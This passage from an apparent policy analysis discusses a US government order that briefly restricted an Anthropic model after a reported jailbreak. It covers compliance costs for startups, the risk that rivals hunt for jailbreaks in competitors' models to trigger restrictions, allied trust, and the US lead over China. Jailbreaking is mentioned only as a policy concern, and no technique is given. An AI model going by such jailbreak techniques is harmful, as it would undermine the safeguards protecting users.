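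The rules that follow a cutoff may eventually matter more than the lost weeks. Identity checks, government tests and a team that handles jailbreak reports around the clock are expensive even for a company with few customers. If they cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a startup with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. A delay before release also hurts a startup more because it may have no other product to sell, as OpenAI did with its older models while GPT-5.6 was delayed.

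Customers face similar costs. Greenberg Traurig advises companies that use restricted models to consider internal controls on who can use them. A large bank already has a compliance department that could set these up, while a firm of ten people would have to hire someone or avoid the model. Approval lists can widen the gap, because only approved security firms can offer clients work done with Mythos 5.

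Strict rules for hosted models could also help developers of open-weight models, who don't have to check each user. This would favour Chinese companies, as well as Amazon and Meta, which also publish weights.

Another danger is that a competitor or supplier could trigger a restriction. Amazon, which both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, lost sales when its report led to the June order, but the next company to report a flaw might have more to gain. A rival could search another company's model for jailbreaks, report the worst one to officials, and win several weeks of sales if the officials acted the same evening.

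Officials should consider competitors' reports, because competitors have the skill and motive to find real flaws. They could ask the reporting company to disclose its interests, and have an independent laboratory try the same technique on that company's models and other leading ones. R Street complains that the government restricted Anthropic but not GPT-5.5, although the technique reportedly worked on both. If officials had made a quick comparison before the order, they would have had to restrict both companies or explain why they treated them differently.

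### Trust in American suppliers or a few months' lead

Much of the criticism of the June order concerned trust. CEPA warned that allied governments building on American frontier AI now know Washington can cut them off and leave them no real means of appeal. R Street called the order an effective advertisement for national alternatives and pointed out that any later administration could use the same tool against any company. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the lost trust will be hard to regain even though Commerce reversed its decision.

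They also argue that denying access does not keep America ahead, because the gap with China narrowed during three years of chip controls. But China might have caught up faster without the controls, so this does not prove they failed. By late 2026 there were signs that the controls were slowing Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts access to rented chips and American companies make distillation harder. Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips.

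David Sacks, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, puts the American lead at six to nine months and says that "every month counts". A lead of that length gives defenders time to repair software and may give democracies room to slow down, as Dario Amodei argued in September. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Without a clear target, officials can justify almost any restriction by saying it might extend the lead.

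Withdrawing a hosted model is also unlikely to add many months to China's lag behind the US. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. Chinese developers learn partly from models that American companies release, so keeping a model off the market can slow them. An 18-day withdrawal might therefore delay this learning by about 18 days, or less if they were learning mainly from other models.

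William Reinsch, who used to run export controls at the Commerce Department, thinks both sides are partly wrong. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that weak controls let rivals acquire dangerous technology, while strict ones cut the revenue that American companies need for their next products. Strict controls also encourage customers to buy elsewhere and other countries to develop replacements. He has seen this happen with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption, among other products.

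He adds that those who want to sell American technology everywhere ignore how much of it will reach China and Russia anyway. He also doubts that better safeguards can solve the problem, because no technical fix is permanent. He therefore advises trying to outpace the competitor instead of hindering it.
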